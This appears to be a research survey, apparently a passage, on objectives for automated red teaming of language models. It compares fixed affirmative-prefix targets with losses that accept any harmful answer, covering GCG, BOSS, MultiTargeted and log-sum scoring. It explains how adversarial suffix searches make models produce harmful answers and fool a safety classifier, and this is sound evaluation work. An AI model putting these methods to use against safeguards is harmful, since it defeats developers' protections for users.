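# Set-valued objectives in automated red teaming: does accepting any harmful answer find more failures and map them better?

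## What automated red teaming searches for

Automated red teaming uses software to find prompts that make a language model, called the target model, produce harmful output. Usually the model's developers or outside evaluators run the search, and they want to find weaknesses in time to fix them.

Automated red teaming software scores each prompt it tries, and researchers disagree about what the score should reward. Most gradient-based methods use a single-target objective, which rewards a prompt for making the model likely to produce one fixed text. A set-valued objective rewards a prompt for eliciting any of many harmful texts. The choice affects how many failures a search finds, and perhaps whether those failures resemble the ones it misses.

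### How a model answers, and what safety training changes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The text that grows after a prompt in this way is a continuation, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

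p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y is a continuation of T tokens. A model spreads probability over an enormous number of possible answers, and any particular long answer is very unlikely. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 20-token text has a probability of about 12%, and a 200-token text has a probability of less than one in a billion. Testers who want a single fixed target therefore choose a short one.

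In safety training, developers further train a model by showing it examples of refusals or rewarding answers that people rate as safe. This makes harmful answers less likely but doesn't reduce their probability to zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The larger figures may be too high, since a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, at random, would by itself mark about 63% of requests as producing a harmful answer.

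A harmful answer can therefore be a rare response to an ordinary prompt or a common response to an unusual one. Red teamers mostly look for the second kind. There are far too many prompts to check, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of just 20 tokens. People can write only a tiny sample, even when they work at scale. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), for example, released 38,961 attacks. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* that the expense of paying people to write tests limits both the number and the variety of the tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

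### Failures among outputs, failures among prompts

A "wider" search can mean two different things, and a precise definition of failure helps to separate them. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) give one in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*. They write X for the set of all prompts, Y for the set of all responses, and D* for the subset of Y that is unsafe. An attack succeeds when it finds a prompt in X whose response falls in D*. For simplicity, they keep D* the same for every prompt, though they note that it could depend on the prompt. They also distinguish D* from the approximate definition a developer works with, since nobody can write down exactly which texts are unsafe.

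In most red teaming, whether a response is harmful depends on the prompt. An invented news story is harmless when somebody asks for satire but may be harmful when somebody asks for propaganda. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a separate set for each request, containing every response that meets the standard for a harmful answer to that request. This accepted set, A, contains only outputs.

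The failure region lies among prompts. To define it, add up the probabilities of all the continuations in the accepted set:

F(x) = Σ p(y | x), summed over every y in A

The failure region is the set of prompts for which F(x) reaches some threshold, say one half. Jones and colleagues call a quantity like F(x) the elicitation probability of a prompt, and they measure the share of prompts from a given source that exceeds a threshold. The size of a failure region can only be given as a share of prompts from a stated source, and that share may differ greatly between ordinary users' questions and questions that a machine wrote to cause trouble.

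Researchers also differ over the shape of the region. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that failures form extended regions, where many different prompts lead to similar bad answers, rather than isolated points. They describe these regions using two measured properties of a prompt, called descriptors: how indirectly it makes the request and how much authority its writer claims. *Snare* (2026), a paper on defences, likewise locates the weakness in regions of the input space where harmful completions are likely.

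Kim and colleagues showed that a model can still fail on many prompts even when the definition of an unsafe output is unambiguous. They defined a response as unsafe if and only if it contained the word "purple", and trained three models to avoid the word. Before training, the models avoided it on 11% to 15% of test questions designed to bring it up. After the best of the training methods, all three avoided it every time. The researchers then used gradients to search for strings of tokens to append to the questions. With these strings, the trained models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. Training had removed the failures on questions like those in the training data but left many on other prompts.

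### A worked example

Suppose a publisher has trained a model never to reveal the ending of a novel. This example has five prompts arranged in a row, and each can lead to four kinds of continuation. All the numbers are invented.

| Prompt | Ending in one plain sentence | Ending told as a scene | Ending in a list | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
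| 3 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

If only the plain sentence counts as a failure and the threshold is one half, the failure region contains prompts 1 and 2. If all three ways of giving away the ending count, the scores become 0.80, 0.70, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.05, and the region doubles to prompts 1 to 4. No single kind of answer to prompt 4 is likely, but the model still gives the ending away 65% of the time. In general, at a fixed threshold, adding texts to the accepted set can only enlarge the failure region or leave it unchanged.

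Suppose a search starts at one prompt, moves to whichever neighbour scores best, and stops when neither neighbour scores higher. From prompt 2, it ends at prompt 1 under both the narrow and wide scores, even though the wide score's region is twice as large. From prompt 5, the narrow search stops at prompt 4, which scores 0.10, while the wide search continues to prompt 3, a real failure. Across all five starting points, the narrow search finds one of the two prompts in its region and the wide search finds two of the four in its own, so the wide search finds more failures but the same share of them. With different scores, the wide search could do better or worse than this, so only experiments can show whether a wider target helps, and by how much.

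In real attacks, the usual single target is an affirmative prefix, a fixed compliant opening that stands in for a full harmful answer. Zhu and colleagues observe that making an opening likely amounts to making the whole set of texts that begin with it likely. Many of those texts are harmless, because the model may open compliantly and then give an empty or sarcastic answer. A prefix target also leaves out harmful answers that open differently, so replacing it with the true accepted set removes some texts from the target and adds others.

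### Judges, success rates and access

In practice, the accepted set is determined by a judge, a person or model that decides whether a continuation is harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge as a function that takes a response and a prompt and returns 0 or 1. It distinguishes this function from the "oracle" criterion, the verdict that the tester wants but usually cannot obtain. Judges make mistakes, and they also differ in what they are meant to detect. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight judges and found that some count any response that does not refuse as a success, while others count only output that could plausibly cause harm. A tester who picks a lenient judge therefore widens the accepted set before the search begins.

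The attack success rate is the share of requests or attempts that the judge counts as failures of the target model. Rates per request and rates per attempt are not interchangeable. Chouldechova and colleagues note that published rates normally count requests, and that some studies count a request as a success if any one of many attempts works. A prompt that draws a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 98% chance of drawing at least one in 392 attempts, so a rate means little without the number of attempts. The rate also does not reflect variety, since a method that finds one working prompt for each request scores the same as a method that finds a hundred different ones. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 report an attack success rate and only 11 measure the diversity of the attacks.

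A tester's access to the model determines what they can compute. A tester with white-box access has the model's weights and can calculate gradients, which estimate how the score would change if one token of the prompt changed. With black-box access, the tester can only send prompts and see the answers, though some services offer an intermediate level of access by also returning token probabilities. Access also affects the choice of target. With the weights, a tester can calculate the probability of one short fixed text in a single pass through the model. The total probability of an accepted set is a sum with far too many terms to calculate, so the tester has to estimate it from sampled answers and a judge's verdicts on them. This can work without gradients, but each estimate requires a batch of answers.

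### How the disagreement arose

Automated attacks aimed at sets of outputs before they aimed at an affirmative prefix. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used gradients to find short strings that made GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, write racist text. Their loss averaged over a collection of target texts, which in later runs consisted of thirty handwritten statements. Perez and colleagues then had one language model write half a million test questions for a chatbot, and a classifier picked out 18,444 that drew offensive replies. Any offensive reply counted, so the accepted set was broad. When they trained the question-writer with a reward for offensive replies, its success rate rose from 3.7% to over 40%, but 78% of its questions now contained the same word. Researchers call this mode collapse, in which the attacker keeps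 returning to a few kinds of attack. The affirmative prefix became the standard target for gradient attacks with Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, optimises a suffix to append to a request. They granted that many different answers would do, which is partly why they targeted an opening instead of a complete answer. Zhu and colleagues later allowed several openings, chosen to suit each target model. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, stopped using a fixed text as the goal and instead scored prompts by how harmful a judge finds the answers they produce. *ECHO* (2026) uses no affirmative text at all and no gradients.

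Researchers now support four ways of aiming a search, including the older one. Some keep the fixed target and improve the search around it. For example, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, run several short searches and continue the promising ones. Others, including Geisler and colleagues, want the score to count any harmful answer, so that a better score means a more successful attack. Munshi and colleagues want a map of the failures and not just the worst one, so they use quality-diversity search, which keeps the best attack found for each of many kinds. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, train an attacker model to produce prompts in proportion to their scores, because an attacker that only maximises its score tends to repeat itself. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*,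 still described attacks that are both effective and diverse as hard to achieve.

These positions can be combined, since a search could use a set-valued score and also keep one attack of every kind. But their intended benefits differ. Accepting a wider set of answers might find more failures for the same computing effort, or only count the same ones more generously. A search for variety might find different failures, or the same failure in new wording. A map might show where the target model is weak, or only where the search happened to look. Developers who train a model on varied attacks hope to protect it against attacks that nobody has tried yet, but no success rate can establish that protection.

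## The case for one fixed target

Researchers can accept that more than one answer is harmful and still aim a search at one fixed text for practical reasons. A tester with the model's weights can compute the probability of a short text exactly and with little compute, and that probability responds to small changes in the prompt. The tester needs a judge only after the search ends. Because every method minimises the same quantity, testers can also compare how well the methods search. On this view, a fixed target is good enough, and researchers should put their effort into improving the search.

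### How Greedy Coordinate Gradient works

Zou and colleagues wrote their single-target objective as a loss, a number that the search tries to lower:

L(x) = −log p(y* | x)

Here x is the whole prompt, including the suffix, and y* is the affirmative prefix. Because of the logarithm, the loss is a sum with one term per token. Suppose the prefix has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.1. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 23. If a new suffix raises one token's probability to 0.2, the loss falls by about 0.7, although the chance of the whole prefix is still only two in ten billion. The loss therefore measures progress long before any harmful answer appears, whereas a tester who sampled a hundred answers and passed them to a judge might well see only refusals both before and after the change.

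Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, lowers this loss by changing one token of the suffix at a time. In each round, the search uses the gradient to list the 256 most promising replacement tokens for each position. The gradient gives only a linear approximation of how each replacement would change the loss, so the search draws 512 single-token substitutions at random from the lists and runs the model on each resulting prompt to compute the exact loss. It keeps the prompt with the lowest loss and starts the next round from there.

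Zou and colleagues used suffixes of 20 tokens and 500 rounds, which comes to 256,000 exact evaluations for an attack on one request. Each evaluation takes one pass through the model. A tester who judged the same prompts by their answers would have to generate and judge at least one full answer to each. The method in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) reduces the computation further. It keeps the loss and the exact check but estimates the gradient from activations the model has already computed while scoring the target. The estimate can be rough because the exact loss still determines which substitution is kept.

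Even a fixed target takes some care to choose. Zou and colleagues chose a prefix that repeats the request, because a suffix could make the model likely to start with a compliant word just by changing the subject. To look for one suffix that works on many requests, they added up the losses for several requests, each with its own prefix.

Zou and colleagues' results show how much the search method alone can matter. They compared GCG with AutoPrompt, an earlier method that differs mainly in picking a single position to change before each round. With the same number of evaluations, AutoPrompt made Vicuna-7B produce 25% of the exact harmful strings they targeted, and GCG 88%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 3% and 57%.

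The gap between AutoPrompt and GCG was much smaller when any attempt to comply with a request counted as success. With a separate search for each request, AutoPrompt succeeded 95% of the time on Vicuna and GCG 99%, while on Llama they succeeded 45% and 56% of the time. The gap on Llama widened again when one suffix had to work on 100 new requests, with AutoPrompt at 35% and GCG at 84%. A better optimiser therefore helps most when the task is hard, and much of its advantage in producing an exact string can disappear when many answers are acceptable.

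### One score for many methods

A shared loss lets researchers compare search methods directly. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI agents the code and results of 33 published attack methods and had them write better search algorithms. Every method received the same compute budget and minimised the loss on a fixed text. One target model was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, and the fixed text contained a "safe" verdict. The best published method succeeded on 47.5% of 40 held-out harmful requests, and the best agent-written method on 80%. The agents mostly recombined existing techniques and tuned their settings, so the published methods had left much room for improvement.

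The agents also developed algorithms on targets made of ten random tokens, which have no meaning for a search to exploit. The researchers then tried these algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions that an attacker has planted in the text it reads. The best algorithms made the model print a chosen word in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned version of a published method. This is strong evidence that success at hitting fixed targets carries over from one model and task to another.

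In both tests, though, the fixed text was what the attacker wanted. A "safe" verdict gets a message past the filter, and the planted instruction called for one particular word. An affirmative prefix is only a proxy for a harmful answer, and the defects that Zhu and colleagues measured in such prefixes could offset some of the gain from a better search.

A shared loss also doesn't make published success rates comparable. *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) lists five published success rates for GCG on the same model (Llama-2-7B) and benchmark, ranging from 23.7% to 88%. Methods become comparable when one team runs them all with the same budget and judge, as in *Claudini*.

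Even then, the loss is a better guide to success within one model than across models. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis found one suffix for Llama-3.1-8B with a training loss of 1.45, which succeeded on 3 of 100 requests, and another with a loss of 0.55, which succeeded on 71. Two suffixes for Gemma-7B had losses between 0.50 and 0.55 but succeeded less than half as often as the second Llama suffix. Gemma often produced something close to the target opening and then refused.

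### A broader search for the same target

Xiao and colleagues kept the affirmative prefix and changed how the search divides its updates. An ordinary GCG run makes 500 updates to one suffix, always continuing from the current version. Their method, BOSS, divides the same number of updates among several runs. It first makes ten short runs of 30 updates each, then picks four of the resulting suffixes and continues each for 50 more updates. It chooses the final suffix from the ten short-run suffixes and the four extended ones.

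BOSS makes these choices using only the loss on the fixed target. It favors suffixes that reach a low loss on many of the 20 training requests, and ranks them by a mixture of the average loss over all the requests and the average over the hardest half. Hard requests get extra weight because a plain average would keep rewarding reductions in loss on requests where the attack already works, since the loss on those requests stays above zero.

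Xiao and colleagues added BOSS to GCG and to two methods derived from it, I-GCG and GJO. They optimised suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat, tested them on 200 requests and averaged the results over three runs. They also tried the suffixes on seven other models.

| Method | Success on Llama-2, without and with BOSS | Average success on seven other models | Search time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.7% → 78.7% | 52.5% → 69.7% | 471 → 195 |
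| I-GCG | 29.8% → 66.8% | 52.7% → 69.3% | 410 → 172 |
| GJO | 64.3% → 82.7% | 59.1% → 71.6% | 340 → 166 |

These are large gains from the same kind of target, and the method needs no judge until the final test. But breadth doesn't fully explain them. When Xiao and colleagues used their own criteria to pick the four to continue and plain average loss to choose the final suffix, GCG reached 55.0%. When they used average loss to pick the four and their own criteria to choose the final suffix, it reached 65.2%. Using their criteria at both stages raised this to 78.7%, which suggests that the suffix with the lowest average loss is often not the one that works best. GJO is also a partial exception to the fixed-target approach, since it drops some of the constraints that the target imposes. Even without BOSS, it beat GCG by about 20 points on Llama-2.

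Some of the results are weaker or harder to interpret. With GCG, success on Gemma-7B-It rose only from 5.8% to 7.2%. The search time fell by more than half even though the number of updates was the same, which leaves the drop at least partly unexplained. When Xiao and colleagues repeated the experiment with suffixes optimised on Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, GCG's average success rate on the other models rose from 43.1% to 63.4%. But a caption in the paper describes the standard deviations for that experiment as placeholders, so it is not yet clear how stable the result is.

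### One run for each wrong class

The strongest argument for fixed targets comes from image classifiers, where a wide target can mislead a search. A classifier scores each class and outputs the highest-scoring one. An attacker who may change each pixel slightly usually wants any wrong class to outscore the right one. A common loss for this is the highest wrong-class score minus the right class's score. Any wrong class counts as success, but only the highest-scoring wrong class affects the loss at any moment.

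Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, proposed MultiTargeted, an attack that targets each wrong class in a separate run instead of using this loss. Their simplest example has three classes and a single number as input, which the attacker can shift by a limited amount in either direction. The table below uses invented numbers that fit their description. A wrong class's lead is its score minus the right class's score, and the attack succeeds if any lead becomes positive.

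| Shift | Lead of wrong class A | Lead of wrong class B | "Any wrong class" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −1.80 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| −0.5 | −1.40 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| +0.5 | −0.60 | −1.75 | −0.60 |
| +1.0 | −0.20 | −2.50 | −0.20 |

Only class B can outscore the correct class, and only at the left end. A search on the "any wrong class" score moves left and succeeds if it starts left of zero. If it starts right of zero, it moves to the right end, where class A almost outscores the correct class, and gets stuck. A random start therefore succeeds half the time, and two random starts succeed with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%. MultiTargeted also makes two runs, one for each wrong class. The run for class A fails, but the run for class B moves left from any starting point, so the attack always succeeds. In a more lopsided version of the example, two random starts on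 the "any wrong class" score succeed only 25% of the time.

In the novel-ending example, a narrow search got stuck while a wide one found a real failure. Here, a near miss from class A draws the wide search away from the class that can succeed.

Gowal and colleagues then generated a million random linear classifiers, whose scores are weighted sums of the input plus a constant. They counted only cases in which some allowed change could cause a mistake. With three classes and two starts, the ordinary attack succeeded 96.16% of the time and MultiTargeted 100%. The ordinary attack never failed when both wrong classes could win, but it succeeded only 92.39% of the time when just one could. It is therefore weaker on classifiers with few possible mistakes, and a tester who relied on it would call some of them robust when they are not.

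The argument behind these numbers starts from an equality that holds for any classifier:

max over x of max over t [z_t(x) − z_y(x)] = max over t of max over x [z_t(x) − z_y(x)]

Here x ranges over the allowed inputs, t over the wrong classes, y is the right class and z is a class's score. The best attack towards any wrong class is also the best of the attacks towards each one, so a tester who splits the problem loses nothing in principle. What changes is how easy each part is to search. The theorem says that MultiTargeted always finds the best attack under three conditions:

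- the scores are linear in the input throughout the allowed region;
- the region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points;
- there is at least one run for every wrong class.

Under these conditions each lead is a linear function, so a search that keeps climbing cannot stop at a false peak. But the maximum of several linear functions can have false peaks, as the table shows.

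Deep networks are not linear, and Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover them in general. They also construct cases in which the "any wrong class" loss does better. Their experimental results were mixed too. They attacked models trained to resist such attacks, giving each method the same number of gradient computations. On a model for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the ordinary attack lowered accuracy to 44.51% and MultiTargeted to 44.05%. On a model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the ordinary attack was stronger, lowering accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 models behave almost linearly near each image and the MNIST model does not. The theorem therefore seems to identify a real effect, but on these models it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

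### Pooled openings in language models

The nearest equivalent for language models is to try several fixed openings and count the target model as failing on a request if any of them works. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis did this with three versions of an affirmative opening. They wrote each one into the start of the model's answer, which a tester can do with an open-weight model, and let the model continue. At least one opening worked on 22% of 100 harmful requests for Gemma-7B, 90% for Llama-3.1-8B and 99% for Qwen3-8B.

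The pool added little to the best single opening on Gemma and Qwen, where that opening alone reached 21% and 98%. The clearest gain was on Llama, where the best opening succeeded on 77.1% of the full benchmark's 520 requests and all three together succeeded on 87.7%. Since the models always output their most likely next token, repeating an opening would have produced the same answer, so the extra successes on Llama came from differences between the openings. A tester also doesn't know beforehand which opening suits a model. The standard one reached only 61% on Qwen, 38 points below the pool.

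This experiment tests only half of the argument for fixed targets. It measures how often an opening, once in place, leads to a harmful answer, but not how easily a search can find a prompt that makes the model produce that opening itself.

Zou and colleagues had earlier pooled the results of actual searches. They tested three suffixes from separate GCG runs, plus a fourth that joined all three, on models they had not optimised against. On GPT-4, the best single suffix succeeded on 34.5% of requests and the pool on 46.9%. On Claude 1, the figures were 38.4% and 47.9%. All the runs used affirmative prefixes as targets, so separate searches can reach different failures even when the target stays the same. However, the pool had up to four attempts at each request, and a fair comparison would give a single method the same number.

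### Inside the loss or across runs

Someone who favours wider targets can reply that this concedes the main point, because a tester who runs one search per target and counts success on any of them is already conducting a set-valued campaign. Gowal and colleagues themselves classify MultiTargeted as an untargeted attack with a different loss. The reply seems right, and it narrows the dispute. Both sides can accept many answers as failures, but they disagree about whether to combine the targets inside the loss, so that one search covers them all, or to run a separate search for each target and combine the results.

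Research on image classifiers offers some evidence for combining results across runs. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack, which includes attacks aimed at nine wrong classes and takes the worst result for each image. They combined attacks because those of similar overall strength often succeed on different images.

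Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, compared the two arrangements more directly. With a budget of 100 steps, they tested three ways of combining two loss functions on 15 CIFAR-10 models. Two separate 50-step runs, pooled afterwards, beat a weighted sum of the losses on every model. A single run that switched from one loss to the other after 50 steps beat the pooled runs on every model. On one model, accuracy fell to 51.59% under the better of two weighted sums, 50.75% under the pooled runs and 50.29% under the switching run. Antoniou and colleagues think switching wins because the later stage builds on the progress of the earlier one, which separate runs discard. Both losses accept any wrong class, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about mixtures of targets.

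The case for separate runs is weaker with language models. A ten-class image problem has nine wrong answers, so a tester can run one search for each. A harmful request has far too many harmful answers to target individually, so the tester has to choose a few openings and hope that they lead to the rest. Each additional target also leaves less of the budget for the others. Xiao and colleagues found a similar limit when they varied the number of short runs within 500 updates, with results often peaking at around ten runs. The theorem doesn't apply either, because prompts consist of separate tokens and do not form a convex region.

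An image classifier fails when any one wrong class scores highest, so an attack can search for each wrong class separately and keep the best result. A language model's chance of giving a harmful answer is a sum over all the harmful answers, and separate searches for each answer do not necessarily find the prompt with the highest sum. In the example of the novel's ending, prompt 4 scores 0.65 when all three versions count. Separate searches for the plain sentence and the scene would both rank another prompt higher. A search for the list would rank prompt 4 first, but with a score of only 0.30, below the threshold for a failure. Separate runs could still record it as a failure if a judge read the answers, but none of their scores would measure how often the model gives away the ending.

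## The case for accepting any harmful answer

A tester wants to know whether a model will give a harmful answer, and the answer's exact wording rarely matters. People who favour set-valued objectives therefore object to using an affirmative prefix as the target, because it excludes harmful answers that start differently and a harmless answer can easily satisfy it.

### How a fixed target misleads a search

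Zhu and colleagues found both faults when they ran GCG with the standard affirmative prefix on four models and labelled 800 answers by hand. Attacks that reached a lower loss were refused outright less often, but more than 80% of them still failed because the models gave more incomplete, off-topic or sarcastic answers instead. Starting the answer with the whole prefix, which is equivalent to a loss of zero, did little better. An answer had to be complete, on topic and realistic to count as a success, so a more lenient judge would have passed some of the answers that failed.

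The standard prefix was too narrow a target for Llama-3, which seldom starts an answer with the prefix's first word. GCG had been optimizing for that word even though it has no bearing on harm. When Zhu and colleagues removed it from the target, GCG reached lower losses and more attacks succeeded.

Geisler and colleagues describe an attack on Gemma 1.1 7B whose suffix made the model start with the target opening more than 60% of the time, yet the model then gave a harmless, almost mocking answer. They argue that a loss should be consistent, meaning that a better value always indicates a stronger attack. A loss based on an affirmative prefix is not consistent, so even a perfect search could return a useless prompt. *ECHO* makes the same objection, that a target string is a proxy for compliance and not for harm.

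An inconsistent loss also makes a failed attack hard to interpret. The model may be robust, or it may only be good at avoiding one opening. Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers have trained newer models to avoid the standard prefix, or to correct themselves after producing it. If so, tests with that prefix will make those models look safer than they are.

### The ideal objective

Zhu and colleagues write down the loss that a tester would use if computing were free:

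L_A(x) = −log Σ p(y | x), summed over every y in A

The sum is F(x), the total probability of the accepted set, so this loss falls only when a harmful answer becomes more likely. With a threshold of one half, a prompt is in the failure region exactly when its loss is at most log 2 (about 0.69).

Nobody can compute this loss exactly, because the sum has too many terms, and estimating it from samples during a search takes a lot of compute. Drawing 100 answers to each of the 256,000 prompts in a GCG run would require generating and judging 25.6 million answers, and on a well-defended model nearly all the early ones would be refusals.

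A tester can instead replace A with a short list of known harmful answers. If the list contains complete answers, their total probability cannot exceed F(x). A high total then means that the model is likely to give a harmful answer, but a low total may only mean that the list lacks the harmful answers this model is most likely to give. Zhu and colleagues list openings instead, which are easier to work with because they are far more likely than complete answers. But the total then also counts harmless texts that begin the same way, so it may exceed F(x). They also make sure that no opening on the list is the beginning of another, since the sum would otherwise count some texts twice.

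### Four ways to score a set

A tester who has a list of K answers must still choose how to combine them. Researchers in semantic parsing faced this choice earlier, because they train models to translate sentences into programs, and many different programs can give the correct result. *Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations* (2018) compares training on the total probability of the correct programs, on the expected reward, and on the single correct program that the model ranks highest. Each has a counterpart in red teaming, and averaging the logarithms of the answers' probabilities is a fourth option.

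Let pₖ be the probability that the model gives answer k after prompt x. The last column of the table shows how strongly each answer influences the search.

| Loss | Formula | Weight of answer k in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Best member | −log max pₖ | 1 for the likeliest answer, 0 for the others |
| Log of the sum | −log Σ pₖ | pₖ / Σ pᵢ |
| Average of the logs | −(1/K) Σ log pₖ | 1/K |
| Expected judge score | −Σ rₖpₖ | rₖpₖ |

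The expected judge score needs no list of answers because it sums over everything the model might say, where rₖ is the judge's score for answer k, from 0 to 1. Geisler and colleagues show that it equals the probability of harm if the judge is calibrated, meaning that 30% of the answers scored 0.3 are harmful, and likewise for every other score. If the judge is poorly calibrated, the search can favour prompts whose answers the judge scores too high. Suppose a judge gives 0.4 to an empty promise to help. A prompt that always draws empty promises then scores 0.4, while a prompt that draws a fully harmful answer 30% of the time and a refusal otherwise scores only 0.3.

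The next table applies the four losses to three invented prompts and a list of three accepted answers. The judge scores each accepted answer 1 and everything else 0. Lower is better in the first three rows of results. The last row leaves out the minus sign, so higher is better there.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the three answers | 0.020, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.010, 0.010, 0.010 | 0.600, 0.000001, 0.000001 |
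| Best member | 3.91 | 4.61 | 0.51 |
| Log of the sum | 3.82 | 3.51 | 0.51 |
| Average of the logs | 5.91 | 4.61 | 9.38 |
| Expected judge score | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.600 |

Prompt B is more dangerous than prompt A because it draws an accepted answer 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.2% for A. The log of the sum ranks them correctly, but the best-member loss ranks A higher because it counts only the most likely accepted answer, which has a probability of 0.020 under A. The sum is between one and K times its largest term, where K is the number of accepted answers, so the two losses differ by at most log K. That is 1.1 for three answers but 13.8 for a million, so a tester with a short list loses little by using the best-member loss.

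The average of the logs wrongly gives prompt C the worst score of the three. The model gives a harmful answer to C 60% of the time, but C scores badly because it makes two of the answers very unlikely. A prompt scores well on this average only if it makes every answer likely. That suits a search for one suffix that has to work on many requests, which is why GCG adds up its losses over requests, but it doesn't suit a list of alternatives when any one of them would do.

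### Where the gradient goes

The gradient of the log-sum loss takes two lines to derive. Write S for the sum of the pₖ. The gradient of log S is the gradient of S divided by S, and the gradient of each pₖ is pₖ times the gradient of log pₖ. Therefore:

∇ log S = Σ (pₖ / S) ∇ log pₖ

This gradient is an average of the gradients a tester would get by targeting each answer alone, weighted by each answer's share of the total probability. The three answers have equal weights at prompt B, while at prompt A the first answer has a weight of 0.020/0.022, or 91%.

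*From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version in which answers can be harmful to different degrees. Each answer's weight is proportional to its probability multiplied by its harmfulness. At any prompt, trying to increase expected harm is therefore equivalent to trying to increase the likelihood of targets drawn according to these weights. The weights change whenever the prompt does. The log-sum loss thus works like a fixed-target loss whose targets are redrawn at every step, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

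For a single request, the gradients of the expected judge score and the log of the sum point in the same direction but differ greatly in size. The weights in the log-sum gradient add to 1, while those in the expected-score gradient add to F(x), which may be one in a million at the start. Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) trained the same semantic parser with both kinds of weight in *From Language to Programs*. On three-sentence tests in three domains, the log-sum weights gave accuracies of 61.3%, 65.2% and 50.8%, and the expected-reward weights gave less than 1% in each. *Learning from Executions for Semantic Parsing* (2021) also reports that expected-reward training had trouble converging and log-sum training did not.

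These results probably exaggerate the difference for prompt search. GCG uses the gradient only to rank replacement tokens, and multiplying every entry by the same small number doesn't change the ranking. The gradient's size does matter when one suffix has to work on several requests. Suppose suffix 1 gets a harmful answer 90% of the time on one request and 0.1% on another, while suffix 2 gets one 30% of the time on each. Adding the expected scores favours suffix 1, at 0.901 to 0.600. Adding their logs favours suffix 2, because the log heavily penalises a near-zero probability on any one request.

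Both versions fail when every sampled answer is a refusal, because the plain estimate of the expected-score gradient is then zero and the log-sum estimate divides zero by zero. Xu and colleagues argue that drawing targets from the harm-weighted distribution avoids this problem, but they acknowledge that this distribution is hard to sample from while harmful answers are rare. Geisler and colleagues add a ready-made harmful answer to their samples for the same reason. So a set-valued search on a well-defended model often begins with a target that somebody supplied.

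Xu and colleagues' own substitute, OPUR, is designed for agents, which are models that call software tools. It samples the agent's outputs, inserts the name of a harmful tool where the agent seems most likely to accept it, and looks for a suffix that makes the edited texts likely. On the AgentHarm benchmark, OPUR succeeded on 75% of tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with about 62% for the best version of UDora, an earlier method that makes similar edits. On Ministral-8B the two tied at 99%. Every edited text in a given attack contains the same tool name, so the gain on Llama is evidence for varying the text around a fixed target but little evidence for accepting many kinds of harm.

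### Why a wide loss can settle on one answer

The 91% weight at prompt A leads to a feedback loop. Suppose one token substitution would double the first answer's probability, to 0.040, and another would multiply the probabilities of the second and third by ten, to 0.010 each. The total probabilities would be 0.042 and 0.040, so the search selects the first substitution, and the first answer's weight rises to 95%. The search is now close to a single-target search, even though the loss still includes all three answers.

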